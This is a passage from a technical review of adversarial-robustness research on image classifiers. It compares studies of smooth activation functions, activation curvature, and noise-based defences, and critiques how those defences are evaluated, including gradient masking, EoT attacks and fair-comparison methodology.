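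A third defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose the smallest output it keeps is 0.50 and the largest it zeroes is 0.49. A tiny change to the image can swap their ranks, so that the first drops from about 0.5 to 0 and the second jumps from 0 to about 0.5. The gradient describes the network only up to the next such jump, and a layer with thousands of units has many of them. The designers intended these jumps to defeat gradient attacks. But the loss still has an overall slope across the jumps, so Tramèr and colleagues could defeat the defence by averaging the gradient over random points around the image.

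### Smooth activations in adversarial training

The second claim starts from the opposite idea, that the activation should give better gradients. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero. Each step of adversarial training uses gradients to build the attack and then to update the weights, so a poor gradient can harm both.

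They tested this by changing only the gradients. The network kept ReLU when computing its answers, but in the backward pass they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth function called parametric softplus,

$$f(x) = \tfrac1\alpha\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. The finished model is still an ordinary ReLU network, so any gain must come from better training. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack. The test was a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, and the accuracies were, in per cent:

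| Where training used the smooth slope | Untouched images | Under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Building the attacks | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Robust accuracy rose to 38.7% when the forward pass also used softplus. The best activation was SiLU, also known as Swish, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid to give $x/(1+e^{-x})$. The network with SiLU reached 42.3%, compared with 39.4% for a ReLU network three times as deep.

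Two further experiments support the view that smoothness caused the gain in robust accuracy. Most smooth activations give non-zero outputs for negative inputs, which could also have explained the gain, so Xie and colleagues built a smooth activation that outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does. It still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also varied the parameter of ELU, which is smooth when the parameter equals 1 and has an increasingly sharp kink as it rises. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at 1 to 33.2% at 2. A variant that stays smooth at every value lost only half a percentage point over the same range.

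Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly converged, and a budget of 16/255 defeated the network completely. If misleading gradients weakened the attack on either network, it was more likely the ReLU one. When Xie and colleagues used the smooth slope in a one-step attack on ReLU networks, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 48.0% with adversarial training and from 16.9% to 12.9% with ordinary training. Still, PGD was the only attack they reported on the ImageNet networks, and a gradient-free attack would have been a useful check.

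### The same activation on other data

Three later studies compared SiLU with ReLU on CIFAR-10, and two of them found that SiLU did worse. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust models to find out which choices matter. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied how sharply activations bend, as did Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. The last column gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when SiLU replaced ReLU:

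| Study | Data and network | Training | Test attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | One-step attack | PGD, 200 steps | +9.3 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Ten-step attack | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted | +0.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same, with 500,000 extra images | Ten-step attack | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted | +1.1 |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ten-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | −1.7 |
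| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ten-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | −0.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | DAJAT | AutoAttack | −3.3 |

The CIFAR tests used a budget of 8/255. AutoPGD is the APGD attack in AutoAttack, and MultiTargeted is an attack that tries the wrong classes as targets. DAJAT is a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation.

Gowal and colleagues provide the best measure of chance variation. They trained their ReLU baseline ten times and got 50.80% with a spread of ±0.23 points, or 58.41% ± 0.25 with the extra images. If those spreads are standard deviations, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about a third of a point, so SiLU's gains are probably real, though small. By comparison, averaging the network's weights over training added 1.41 points without the extra images. The ranking of the other activations changed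 when the researchers added the extra images. They concluded that smoothness doesn't reliably help and that ReLU "remains a good choice".

It is less clear why SiLU does worse than ReLU on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Xie and colleagues found the same with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU, another smooth activation, gained 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. SiLU and ELU also had higher training error than ReLU, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so these networks underfitted the data. A larger network may tolerate this poorer fit, which would explain why SiLU helped the WideResNet. However, the experiments differ in dataset, network and training attack, so testing this explanation would require varying them one at a time.

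### How sharply the activation bends

Singla and colleagues proposed that curvature is the property that matters, defined as the largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative, $\max|\sigma''|$. A ReLU is straight except at its kink, where the curvature is effectively infinite, while SiLU has a curvature of 0.5.

Their argument concerns the shape of the network's output around an image. Take a classifier with two classes whose score $f$ must rise by $c$ to change the answer. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at the image, and $\nu$ the greatest upward curvature of $f$ in any direction. If $f$ is close to a quadratic function, the minimal distortion $\|\delta^*\|$ in the L2 norm satisfies

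$$\|\delta^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the right-hand side is close to 1 when $\nu$ is tiny, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$, and 0.33 when $\nu = 12$. For a two-layer network, the second derivatives of $f$ are proportional to those of the activation, so an activation that has smaller second derivatives should keep $\nu$ low. However, the formula holds $c$ and $g$ fixed, while training with another activation changes both.

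The experiments show that low curvature reduces overfitting, not that it increases robustness. In adversarial training, a network overfits when its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising after its accuracy on attacked test images has begun to fall. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues' ReLU network correctly classified 82.5% of attacked training images but only 49.3% of attacked test images, while their SiLU network scored 56.2% and 48.9%. SiLU narrowed the gap from 33.2 to 7.3 percentage points because it did worse on the training images, and its test accuracy was also slightly lower.

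The usual remedy for this overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-100, early stopping removed SiLU's advantage. SiLU scored 24.3% and ReLU 18.8% at the end of training, but with early stopping SiLU scored 25.8% and ReLU 25.9%. A paper that reported only the final networks could have presented SiLU as a large improvement in robustness, even though stopping earlier gives ReLU the same benefit.

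Singla and colleagues also varied the curvature within a single family, $x/(1+e^{-bx})$, which has a curvature of $b/2$. This function is SiLU when $b = 1$ and approaches ReLU as $b$ grows. Raising the curvature from 0.25 to 5 increased the robust accuracy of the fully trained networks from 45.2% to 50.6%. With early stopping, the version with a curvature of 5 beat ReLU by 0.33 points.

### An optimal range of curvature?

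Yu and colleagues carried this search much further in March 2026. Their family of activations starts with the parametric softplus that Xie and colleagues used, here called $f_0$, and produces each further form from the one before:

$$f_{n+1}(x) = x\,f_n'(x).$$

The first step gives $f_1(x) = x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, the family that Singla and colleagues tested. The second gives $f_2$, whose second derivative changes direction several times. In all three forms, $\alpha$ controls how sharply the curve bends at zero. The second derivative of $x f_n'(x)$ is $2f_n''(x) + x f_n'''(x)$, and the last term vanishes at zero, so each step doubles the curvature there. The maximum second derivatives are $\alpha/4$ for $f_0$, $\alpha/2$ for $f_1$ and $\alpha$ for $f_2$. Since $\alpha$ can be adjusted to give all three forms the same maximum curvature, experiments can test whether curvature or the form of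 the function matters.

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with every whole value of $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 for each form, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Plotted against $\alpha$, the three sets of results looked quite different. Plotted against the maximum second derivative, they nearly coincided up to a value of 15, and robust accuracy was highest between 4 and 10. The same range came out best with a WideResNet, with two other kinds of adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100. They then compared the three forms, at a curvature of 7, with common activations. The accuracies are in per cent:

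| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Untouched images | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63 | 48.75 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| $f_0$ | 7.0 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| $f_1$ | 7.0 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| $f_2$ | 7.0 | 86.08 | 54.49 |

(The paper lists 0.362 for Mish, but the function's second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

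They ran each setting only once because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. The exact position of the peak is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead of about three points over ReLU. The three forms with a curvature of 7 can almost be treated as repeat runs, and their scores differ by only 0.3 points. Picking the best of 50 single runs would inflate a score by about half a point if the spread between runs was as small as Gowal and colleagues measured.

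Unequal tuning is a bigger concern. The new family could be tuned over 50 values of $\alpha$, whereas each competing function appeared in one standard form. SiLU is $f_1$ with $\alpha = 1$, so its row in the table shows an untuned member of the winning family.

The curvature of an activation also can't be separated from the size of the network's weights. All three forms satisfy

$$f_\alpha(x) = \tfrac1\alpha f_{\alpha=1}(\alpha x).$$

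Multiplying the weights and biases that lead into a layer by $\alpha$, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by $\alpha$, therefore has the same effect as changing the activation. A SiLU network can compute anything a network with $\alpha = 14$ can if its weights are rescaled this way, with incoming weights 14 times as large. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low curvature to limited expressivity, but $\alpha$ affects which weights training is likely to find, not what the network can express in this strict sense. Training usually starts from small weights and includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps them small, so the best curvature probably depends on the size of the initial weights and the strength of the decay. A range of 4 to 10 may hold for the usual settings but shift under others.

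Other experiments don't fit the range well. Singla and colleagues tested a function with a curvature of 5, equivalent to $f_1$ with $\alpha = 10$. This is well inside the range, yet the function beat ReLU by a third of a point instead of three. They used plain adversarial training and a weaker test attack, and either could explain the smaller gain. On ImageNet, the softplus that Xie and colleagues used has a curvature of 2.5 and was the least robust of their smooth activations, while SiLU, at 0.5, was the most robust. Even in the table above, ELU has a higher curvature than GELU and scores over eight points lower. Curvature seems useful to tune within one family, but a poor way to rank different activations.

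The explanation that Yu and colleagues offer involves the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Researchers have linked flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, to better performance on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to an incoming weight is

$$\big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2,$$

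where $x$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $z$ the total input to the unit, $v$ the unit's outgoing weight, and $f-y$ the network's error. The activation's second derivative appears in the second term, so a sharp bend can make the loss more sharply curved. When they measured the overall size of these second derivatives, it was lowest for activations with a curvature between 4 and 10.

This agrees with the robustness results, but the networks in this measurement had ordinary training, so the measurement doesn't show that flatness made the adversarially trained networks more robust. The formula also doesn't explain why the loss became sharper again below 4, where the second term should shrink.

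### Eleven activations under a one-step attack

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* and concluded instead that ReLU is usually the best choice. They trained networks with eleven activations, three kinds of PGD attack and two learning-rate schedules, for a total of 66 results. Most of the other activations beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both. The researchers suggest TELU, a recent smooth activation, instead when the learning rate changes during training, and CELU, the smooth variant of ELU, when the training attacks are strong.

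They measured robustness in this comparison by accuracy under FGSM, and their headline figure of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 is also an FGSM result. That figure can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack scores of about 50% in the other studies. In a 2026 experiment, the same adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 56.96% under FGSM and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

FGSM is also a poor way to rank activations, because the activation affects the quality of the single gradient that the attack uses. Xie and colleagues found that a one-step attack on an adversarially trained network was 0.7 points weaker when it used ReLU's own slope than when it used a smooth one. A ReLU network could therefore score half a point higher than a smooth network under FGSM and still have more adversarial examples within the budget. An attack with many steps would reduce this bias.

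Dang and colleagues also add a little Gaussian noise to the test images to disrupt adversarial perturbations. They report 83.0% accuracy under DeepFool, higher than the 77.08% clean accuracy they give alongside the FGSM result. The two figures may come from different settings. But a little noise easily undoes attacks that stop at the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, so the high score is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

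### Rescaling activations

Some recent designs keep ReLU and adjust the signals that come out of it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, inserts a module called A3 near the end of an adversarially trained network. For each image, A3 assigns every channel of the network's internal signal a mask value between 0 and 1. It computes a scaling factor from the mask and the strength of the signals, and then shrinks each channel accordingly. During training it also makes an amplified copy of the signals, and extra terms in the loss teach the network to do better with the shrunken signals than with the amplified ones. The paper also tests the trained network with the module switched off, which separates the effect of the module from that of the training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were, in per cent:

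| Network | Untouched images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

AutoAttack confirms a gain of 3.0 points, and on the same data A3 also added 2.3 and 1.4 points to two other kinds of adversarial training. Most of the 3.0 points remain when the module is off, so they come from the changed training. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which suggests that it mainly makes PGD less effective.

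A plausible reason is that the mask's gradient is too small over most of its range to help an attack. Apart from random noise in its formula, the mask is a sigmoid of $z/0.1$, where $z$ is a learned score for the channel. Its slope is 2.5 at $z = 0$ but only about 0.0005 at $z = 1$. The designers chose this function, which has a gradient everywhere, over a hard cut-off because k-winners-take-all had failed through gradient masking.

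The paper's main comparison uses only standard attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack). The obvious adaptive attack would build adversarial examples on the network with A3 switched off, then test them on the complete network, which has the same weights. Another would keep the mask fixed while computing the gradient. If either attack lowered the score below 46.72%, the module itself would contribute nothing to robustness, although the new training method might still be worthwhile.

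### What a fair comparison needs

Ordinary training choices can produce differences of one to three points. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) reports that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than most of the gains from activations in this section. Weight decay also interacts with curvature, as the rescaling argument shows. Training every activation with settings chosen for ReLU is therefore not a neutral test. A fair test gives each activation the same number of trials to tune its weight decay, learning rate and any shape parameter such as $\alpha$.

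Researchers should use a validation set to make all of these choices, including when to stop training, and keep the test images for the final score. They need to use the same early-stopping rule for every activation, because on CIFAR-100 the choice of rule alone determined whether SiLU led ReLU by more than five points or had no lead.

The number of training runs depends on the size of the effect. If single runs have a standard deviation $s$, the difference between the averages of two activations, each trained $n$ times, has a standard error of

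$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $s = 0.25$, as in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, two runs of each activation would usually be enough to detect a gain of 0.8 points, but detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take about eleven runs of each. Results may vary more with other networks, so the study should measure the spread across its own runs. It should also estimate the final effect from different runs than those used to choose the settings, because the chosen settings may have scored well partly by luck, which would inflate the estimate.

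The test attack has to be equally strong against every activation. For a ReLU network, this can mean running PGD once with ReLU's own slope and once with a smooth slope in its place.

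## Experiments on adding noise

Noise accounted for nearly all of the gain in the 2017 defence, and researchers have kept testing it since. How much it helps depends on where it is added. Noise in the training data greatly improves accuracy on randomly corrupted images but helps much less against an attacker. Noise kept on when the model is in use gives higher scores, but some of these gains disappear under a better attack. Noise can also supplement adversarial training, though this usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

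### Noise in training only

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues corrupted part of the CIFAR-10 training set with Gaussian noise, blur or salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to the lowest or highest value. They varied the share of corrupted images from 0 to 100% and trained ten ResNet-18 networks for each setting. When salt-and-pepper noise affected a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained on clean images was right only about 25% of the time. Corrupting 10 to 20% of the training images in the same way raised accuracy on the noisy test images to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91% or higher.

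That is a large gain for very little work. But the experiments tested each network on the kind of corruption it had trained on, and included no adversarial attacks.

Training with noise helps much less against an attacker. In Carlini and Wagner's re-test of the 2017 defence, noise alone raised the mean distortion on CIFAR-10 by 18%, and the attack still fooled the network on every image. In 2019, Ford and colleagues measured robustness to noise and to adversarial examples on the same networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest adversarial example. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training each improved both measures, though noise training improved noise tolerance more and adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example farther away.

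For most images, the two measurements roughly followed the rule for a flat decision boundary, which puts the nearest error at 2.33 times the noise level that causes 1% errors. As a rough guide, a network that withstands the usual L2 budget of 0.5 must therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly at a standard deviation of about 0.21, or 55 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. For the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the standard deviation rises to 0.75 if the boundary depends equally on every pixel, because the network then needs an L2 distance of 1.74. Noise that strong leaves little of the picture to recognise, so noise training alone is unlikely to be enough. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the rule, with adversarial examples further away than its tolerance of noise would predict.

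Scores that combine random and adversarial tests can hide this difference. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) compared training sets of 50,000 images, each set altered by a single method. PGD perturbations gave the best results on adversarial images, and salt-and-pepper noise did best on corrupted ones. But Gaussian noise had the best combined score, because it did fairly well on every kind of image.

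### Noise in training and in use

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, preprocess the network's input during both training and use. They add Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then apply a series of bilateral filters. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are closer and more similar in colour. This smooths flat areas while keeping edges sharp.

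The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than three times that of the 2017 noise on CIFAR-10. Its L2 norm is typically 9.9, while an attacker who changes every value by the full budget of 0.03 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.7.

Stalder and colleagues give a geometric reason for combining noise with a filter. Noise moves an attacked image in a random direction, which helps if the misclassified images occupy a thin filament of image space that is easy to leave. A filter pulls the attacked image back towards natural images, which helps if the misclassified images lie far from the original. An attack that beats one defence may therefore fail against the other. The argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves natural images unchanged, and they acknowledge that no real filter does this.

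They tested the idea on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, without adversarial training. For comparison they also trained a network with "Fast" adversarial training, a cheap version that uses one-step attacks. The first three attacks in the table have an L-infinity budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are in per cent:

| Defence | Untouched images | FGSM | APGD, 10 steps | PGD with EoT, 50 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
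|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 filters | 69.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 43.0 |
| Noise, then 10 filters | 67.9 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 47.2 |
| The same with 50 filters in use | 67.4 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 30.8 | 56.6 |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 20.9 |

Noise alone scores 25.5% under the ordinary L-infinity attack and 12.0% under EoT. The EoT figure is the better estimate, but it could still be too high because the attack averaged only two draws per step, which reduces the random part of the gradient by less than a third. The attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" averaged up to 100 draws.

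The EoT attack used averaging and also took five times as many steps as the ten-step attack. The Fast network has no randomness to average over, yet its accuracy fell from 48.1% under the ten-step attack to 40.3% under the EoT attack, so the ten-step attack was too weak even for an ordinary network. The single-step FGSM attack lowered accuracy more than the ten-step attack did on the Fast network and on every network with noise. Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones among their warning signs.

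The Carlini–Wagner column is even less informative. A well-run version of that attack should fool nearly every network on nearly every image, as it did in the 2017 re-test. Here it ran for 50 steps with a fixed constant $c$ instead of searching for the best one, and with $\kappa = 0$, so fresh noise can easily undo its changes. Under this attack the best preprocessor looks far better than Fast adversarial training, at 56.6% against 20.9%. Under EoT it looks worse, at 30.8% against 40.3%. (Stalder and colleagues rescaled the pixel values for the Fast network only, so the same nominal budget may not have allowed the same change.)

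They describe the benefit of combining noise and filters as supralinear, meaning larger than the sum of the separate gains. Under EoT, noise adds 11.8 points and filters add 1.0, but together they add 18.7. This could be a floor effect. The undefended network's minimal distortions are so small that a filter might double them without raising many above this budget. Once noise has brought them closer to the budget, the same doubling would raise many more above it.

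Results on Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, are consistent with that explanation. The undefended network scored 10.9% at about 4/255, well above the floor, and the supralinear gain disappeared. Under EoT, noise alone scored 36.1%, and noise followed by filters scored 37.1%. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the separate gains had already saturated.

The fifth row of the CIFAR-10 table also needs checking. Raising the number of filters from 10 to 50 after training increased accuracy under EoT by nearly 12 points and hardly affected clean accuracy. The extra filters may remove more of the attacker's changes or make the gradient harder to follow. An evaluator could find out which by building adversarial examples on the version with 10 filters and trying them on the version with 50.

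### Does the randomness itself help?

Earlier tests of adding noise while a model is in use came to different conclusions. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised preprocessing defences it examined, although more randomness made the attacks harder. The extra work matters if an attacker has limited computing time, but it isn't evidence that adversarial examples are absent. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defences without a principled reason for using randomness rarely benefit from adding it.

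By contrast, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a defence with random features against which EoT was no stronger than ordinary PGD. Accuracy also held up under 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and gradient attacks did better than gradient-free and transfer attacks. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the gradients were sound.

When randomness seems to help, something else in the defence may be the cause. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) questions whether randomness contributes anything to many such defences or only makes them harder to test. The order of operations also matters. Dang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to finished adversarial examples, whereas an attacker who knows about the noise would look for changes that survive it.

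### Structured noise inside the network

Noise can also be added to a network's internal signals. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether such noise works better if it resembles the disturbance an attack causes. They used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing.

The researchers first trained an ordinary network and recorded how an attack changed the signals in one layer. From these changes they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit's signal varies and which units vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later layers on clean images. They also kept the noise on when using the retrained network.

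For comparison, they used noise that kept each unit's variance but not the correlations between units ("diagonal"), noise of equal strength in every unit ("identity"), and no noise. They scaled the three kinds of noise to the same average variance so that differences would come from structure and not strength.

With noise in the second layer and an L-infinity budget of 0.16, accuracy under AutoPGD was 33% for the full structure, 8% for diagonal noise, 4% for identity noise and zero without noise. These are averages over ten runs, and the differences are far too large to be chance. (The text also gives 55% for the full structure at a budget of 0.166, but the other results suggest that this figure belongs to a budget of 0.10.)

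The advantage depends heavily on the layer, however. At a budget of 0.10, the accuracies under AutoPGD were, in per cent:

| Layer with noise | Full structure | Diagonal | Identity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 49 | 56 | 50 |
| Second | 54 | 37 | 26 |

In the second layer, noise with the full structure makes the network twice as accurate as identity noise does. But diagonal noise in the first layer does slightly better than the full structure in either layer. Correlations would therefore bring little benefit at this budget if the layer were chosen separately for each kind of noise, although Preble and colleagues found a clearer benefit under stronger attacks.

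The noise doesn't need to come from an attack either. A covariance computed from images with ordinary Gaussian noise gave 69% accuracy at a budget of 0.04, compared with 72% for one computed from AutoPGD. At a budget of 0.18, the Gaussian version did better, with 33% against 25%. The method could therefore skip generating attacks, which would reduce computation. In a second experiment, on a vision transformer classifying CIFAR-10, the full structure also did significantly better at the best noise strength, with four runs per setting.

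Preble and colleagues report no EoT attack, but they need one to compare the three kinds of noise, because noise of equal variance isn't necessarily equally hard to attack. The full structure concentrates the noise in the directions that attacks use, so it may disrupt attacks more than unstructured noise does. If EoT's averaging helped the attacker most against the full structure, the gap would shrink.

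The method is presented as a proof of concept. Adversarial training reached 74% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.10, compared with 57% for structured noise. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Noise in use with adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues also combined their preprocessor with adversarial training, using wide residual networks (WRNs) and extra training images from a diffusion model. In a name such as WRN-28-4, the first number gives the depth and the second the width. The third column gives the number of artificial images in millions, and the accuracies are in per cent:

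| Network | Filters in training / use | Artificial images | Untouched images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WRN-28-4 | None | 1 | 87.44 | 58.28 | |
| WRN-28-4 | 10 / 50 | 1 | 86.32 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WRN-28-10 | None | 1 | 88.96 | 61.60 | |
| WRN-28-10 | 10 / 50 | 1 | 87.70 | 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 / 80 | 1 | 88.24 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | None | 20 | 90.12 | 64.40 | |
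| WRN-28-10 | 20 / 80 | 20 | 90.52 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| WRN-82-12 | 20 / 100 | 50 | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

For the WRN-28-4, the figure to compare with other models is 62.36%. The networks without a preprocessor are deterministic, so averaging does not affect them and their ordinary AutoAttack score is the right baseline. With this comparison, the gain is 4.1 points instead of 9.0.

Whether the largest network set a record also depends on which figure is used. Its 74.32% is higher than the 73.71% of the best earlier model in the comparison, but its 73.00% under EoT is not. The claim that the preprocessor saves training compute needs adjusting too, because Stalder and colleagues based it on the ordinary AutoAttack scores. On the curve they fitted to earlier models, the 4.9 points that the WRN-28-4 loses under EoT correspond to about a threefold difference in training compute.

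Even the EoT scores are probably too high. Stalder and colleagues don't state how many draws this version of AutoAttack averaged. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested AutoAttack with ten draws on another randomised defence and found it weaker than a plain EoT attack. AutoAttack keeps an image once the model has misclassified it. This makes sense for a deterministic model, but a random model may misclassify an image once by chance, so the attacker should look for an image with a high average loss.

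The filters are a second obstacle, because the gradient has to pass back through 50 to 100 of them. Stalder and colleagues designed the TABPDA attack for this problem. It sends the image through the filters without adding the noise. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image is the preprocessor's true average output.

That would be correct for a filter that always used the same weights, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the colours of the pixels. Without noise, the filter treats two neighbouring pixels with the same original value as identical. Noise typically makes them differ by about 0.25, and the colour term in the first filter's formula then cuts the neighbour's weight to about 4% of what it was. The filters therefore smooth the noise-free image much more strongly than the noisy one, so TABPDA attacks a rather different system from the one in use, and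 it takes only ten steps.

The preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points at the standard budgets under every attack in this part of the study, including TABPDA. But its extra advantage at larger budgets mostly disappeared under TABPDA, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filters partly mask the gradient. They add that this masking also hinders the PGD attack used during adversarial training, so the networks may have trained on weakened attacks.

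The gap between the two AutoAttack scores narrows as more filters are used, from 4.9 points with 50 filters to 2.2–2.4 with 80 and 1.3 with 100. Perhaps more filtering removes more of the noise, leaving less for EoT to average away. It may also mask the gradient so thoroughly that averaging no longer helps. A stronger test would combine EoT over many draws with BPDA, using the identity function to approximate the filters. The code is public, so other researchers can run this test.

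### Gaussian regularisation with adversarial training

Noise can also supplement adversarial training without making the finished model random. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, added a penalty on how far Gaussian noise moves the network's logits $h$:

$$L\big(h(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\|h(x+\varepsilon)-h(x)\|_2.$$

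Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.5$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike ordinary noise augmentation, which trains the network to give noisy copies the correct label, this penalty trains it to give them nearly the same logits as the original.

The aim was to resist attacks that the developer hadn't anticipated. Dai and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against a single attack, then tested them on that attack and eleven others. The others included small spatial distortions, changes of colour, and artificial snow. The accuracies are in per cent, and the last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all twelve attacks:

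| Attack in training | Noise penalty | Untouched images | Same attack | Average of the other eleven | All twelve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L2, budget 0.5 | No | 91.1 | 70.0 | 41.9 | 0.1 |
| L2, budget 0.5 | Yes | 86.9 | 68.2 | 47.6 | 4.2 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | No | 85.5 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | 80.7 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 6.3 |

The penalty raised average accuracy under unfamiliar attacks by 5.7 and 4.2 points. It lowered accuracy by between four and five points on untouched images, and by 1.8 and 4.9 points under the attack used in training. An attacker who can choose among all twelve attacks still succeeds on at least about 94% of images.

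The gains were also uneven across attacks. In the L-infinity case, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 34.6% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and from 56.3% to 70.5% under ReColor, which changes the colours. These two attacks account for 93% of the total gain on unfamiliar attacks, while accuracy under the other nine rose by an average of only 0.4 points. StAdv and ReColor each ran for only 20 steps. Training with noise can slow down short attacks, so it would be worth repeating these two with more steps.

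Dai and colleagues tested noise as a substitute that needs less computation than a penalty on the worst-case change in the logits, which requires a search for that change. With L-infinity training, the worst-case penalty gave 83.2% accuracy on clean inputs and 51.5% under the attack used in training, but averaged 49.9% across the other eleven attacks, 2.7 points lower than noise. The choice between them depends on how confident the developer is about which attack to expect.

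The effect of noise can also change when a developer fine-tunes an existing network on a new attack. Dai and colleagues tested such fine-tuning on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 144 pairs of old and new attacks. Penalties based on random noise often lowered accuracy under the more damaging attack in each pair, while the worst-case penalty generally raised it.

### Controls that isolate the noise

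Noise in training can change what a network learns, and noise in use can disturb both the network and the attack. Separating these effects takes two networks of the same design, one trained with noise and one without. The evaluator tests each of them with noise in use and again with the noise switched off, and reports clean accuracy in all four cases:

| | Noise off in use | Noise on in use |
|---|---|---|
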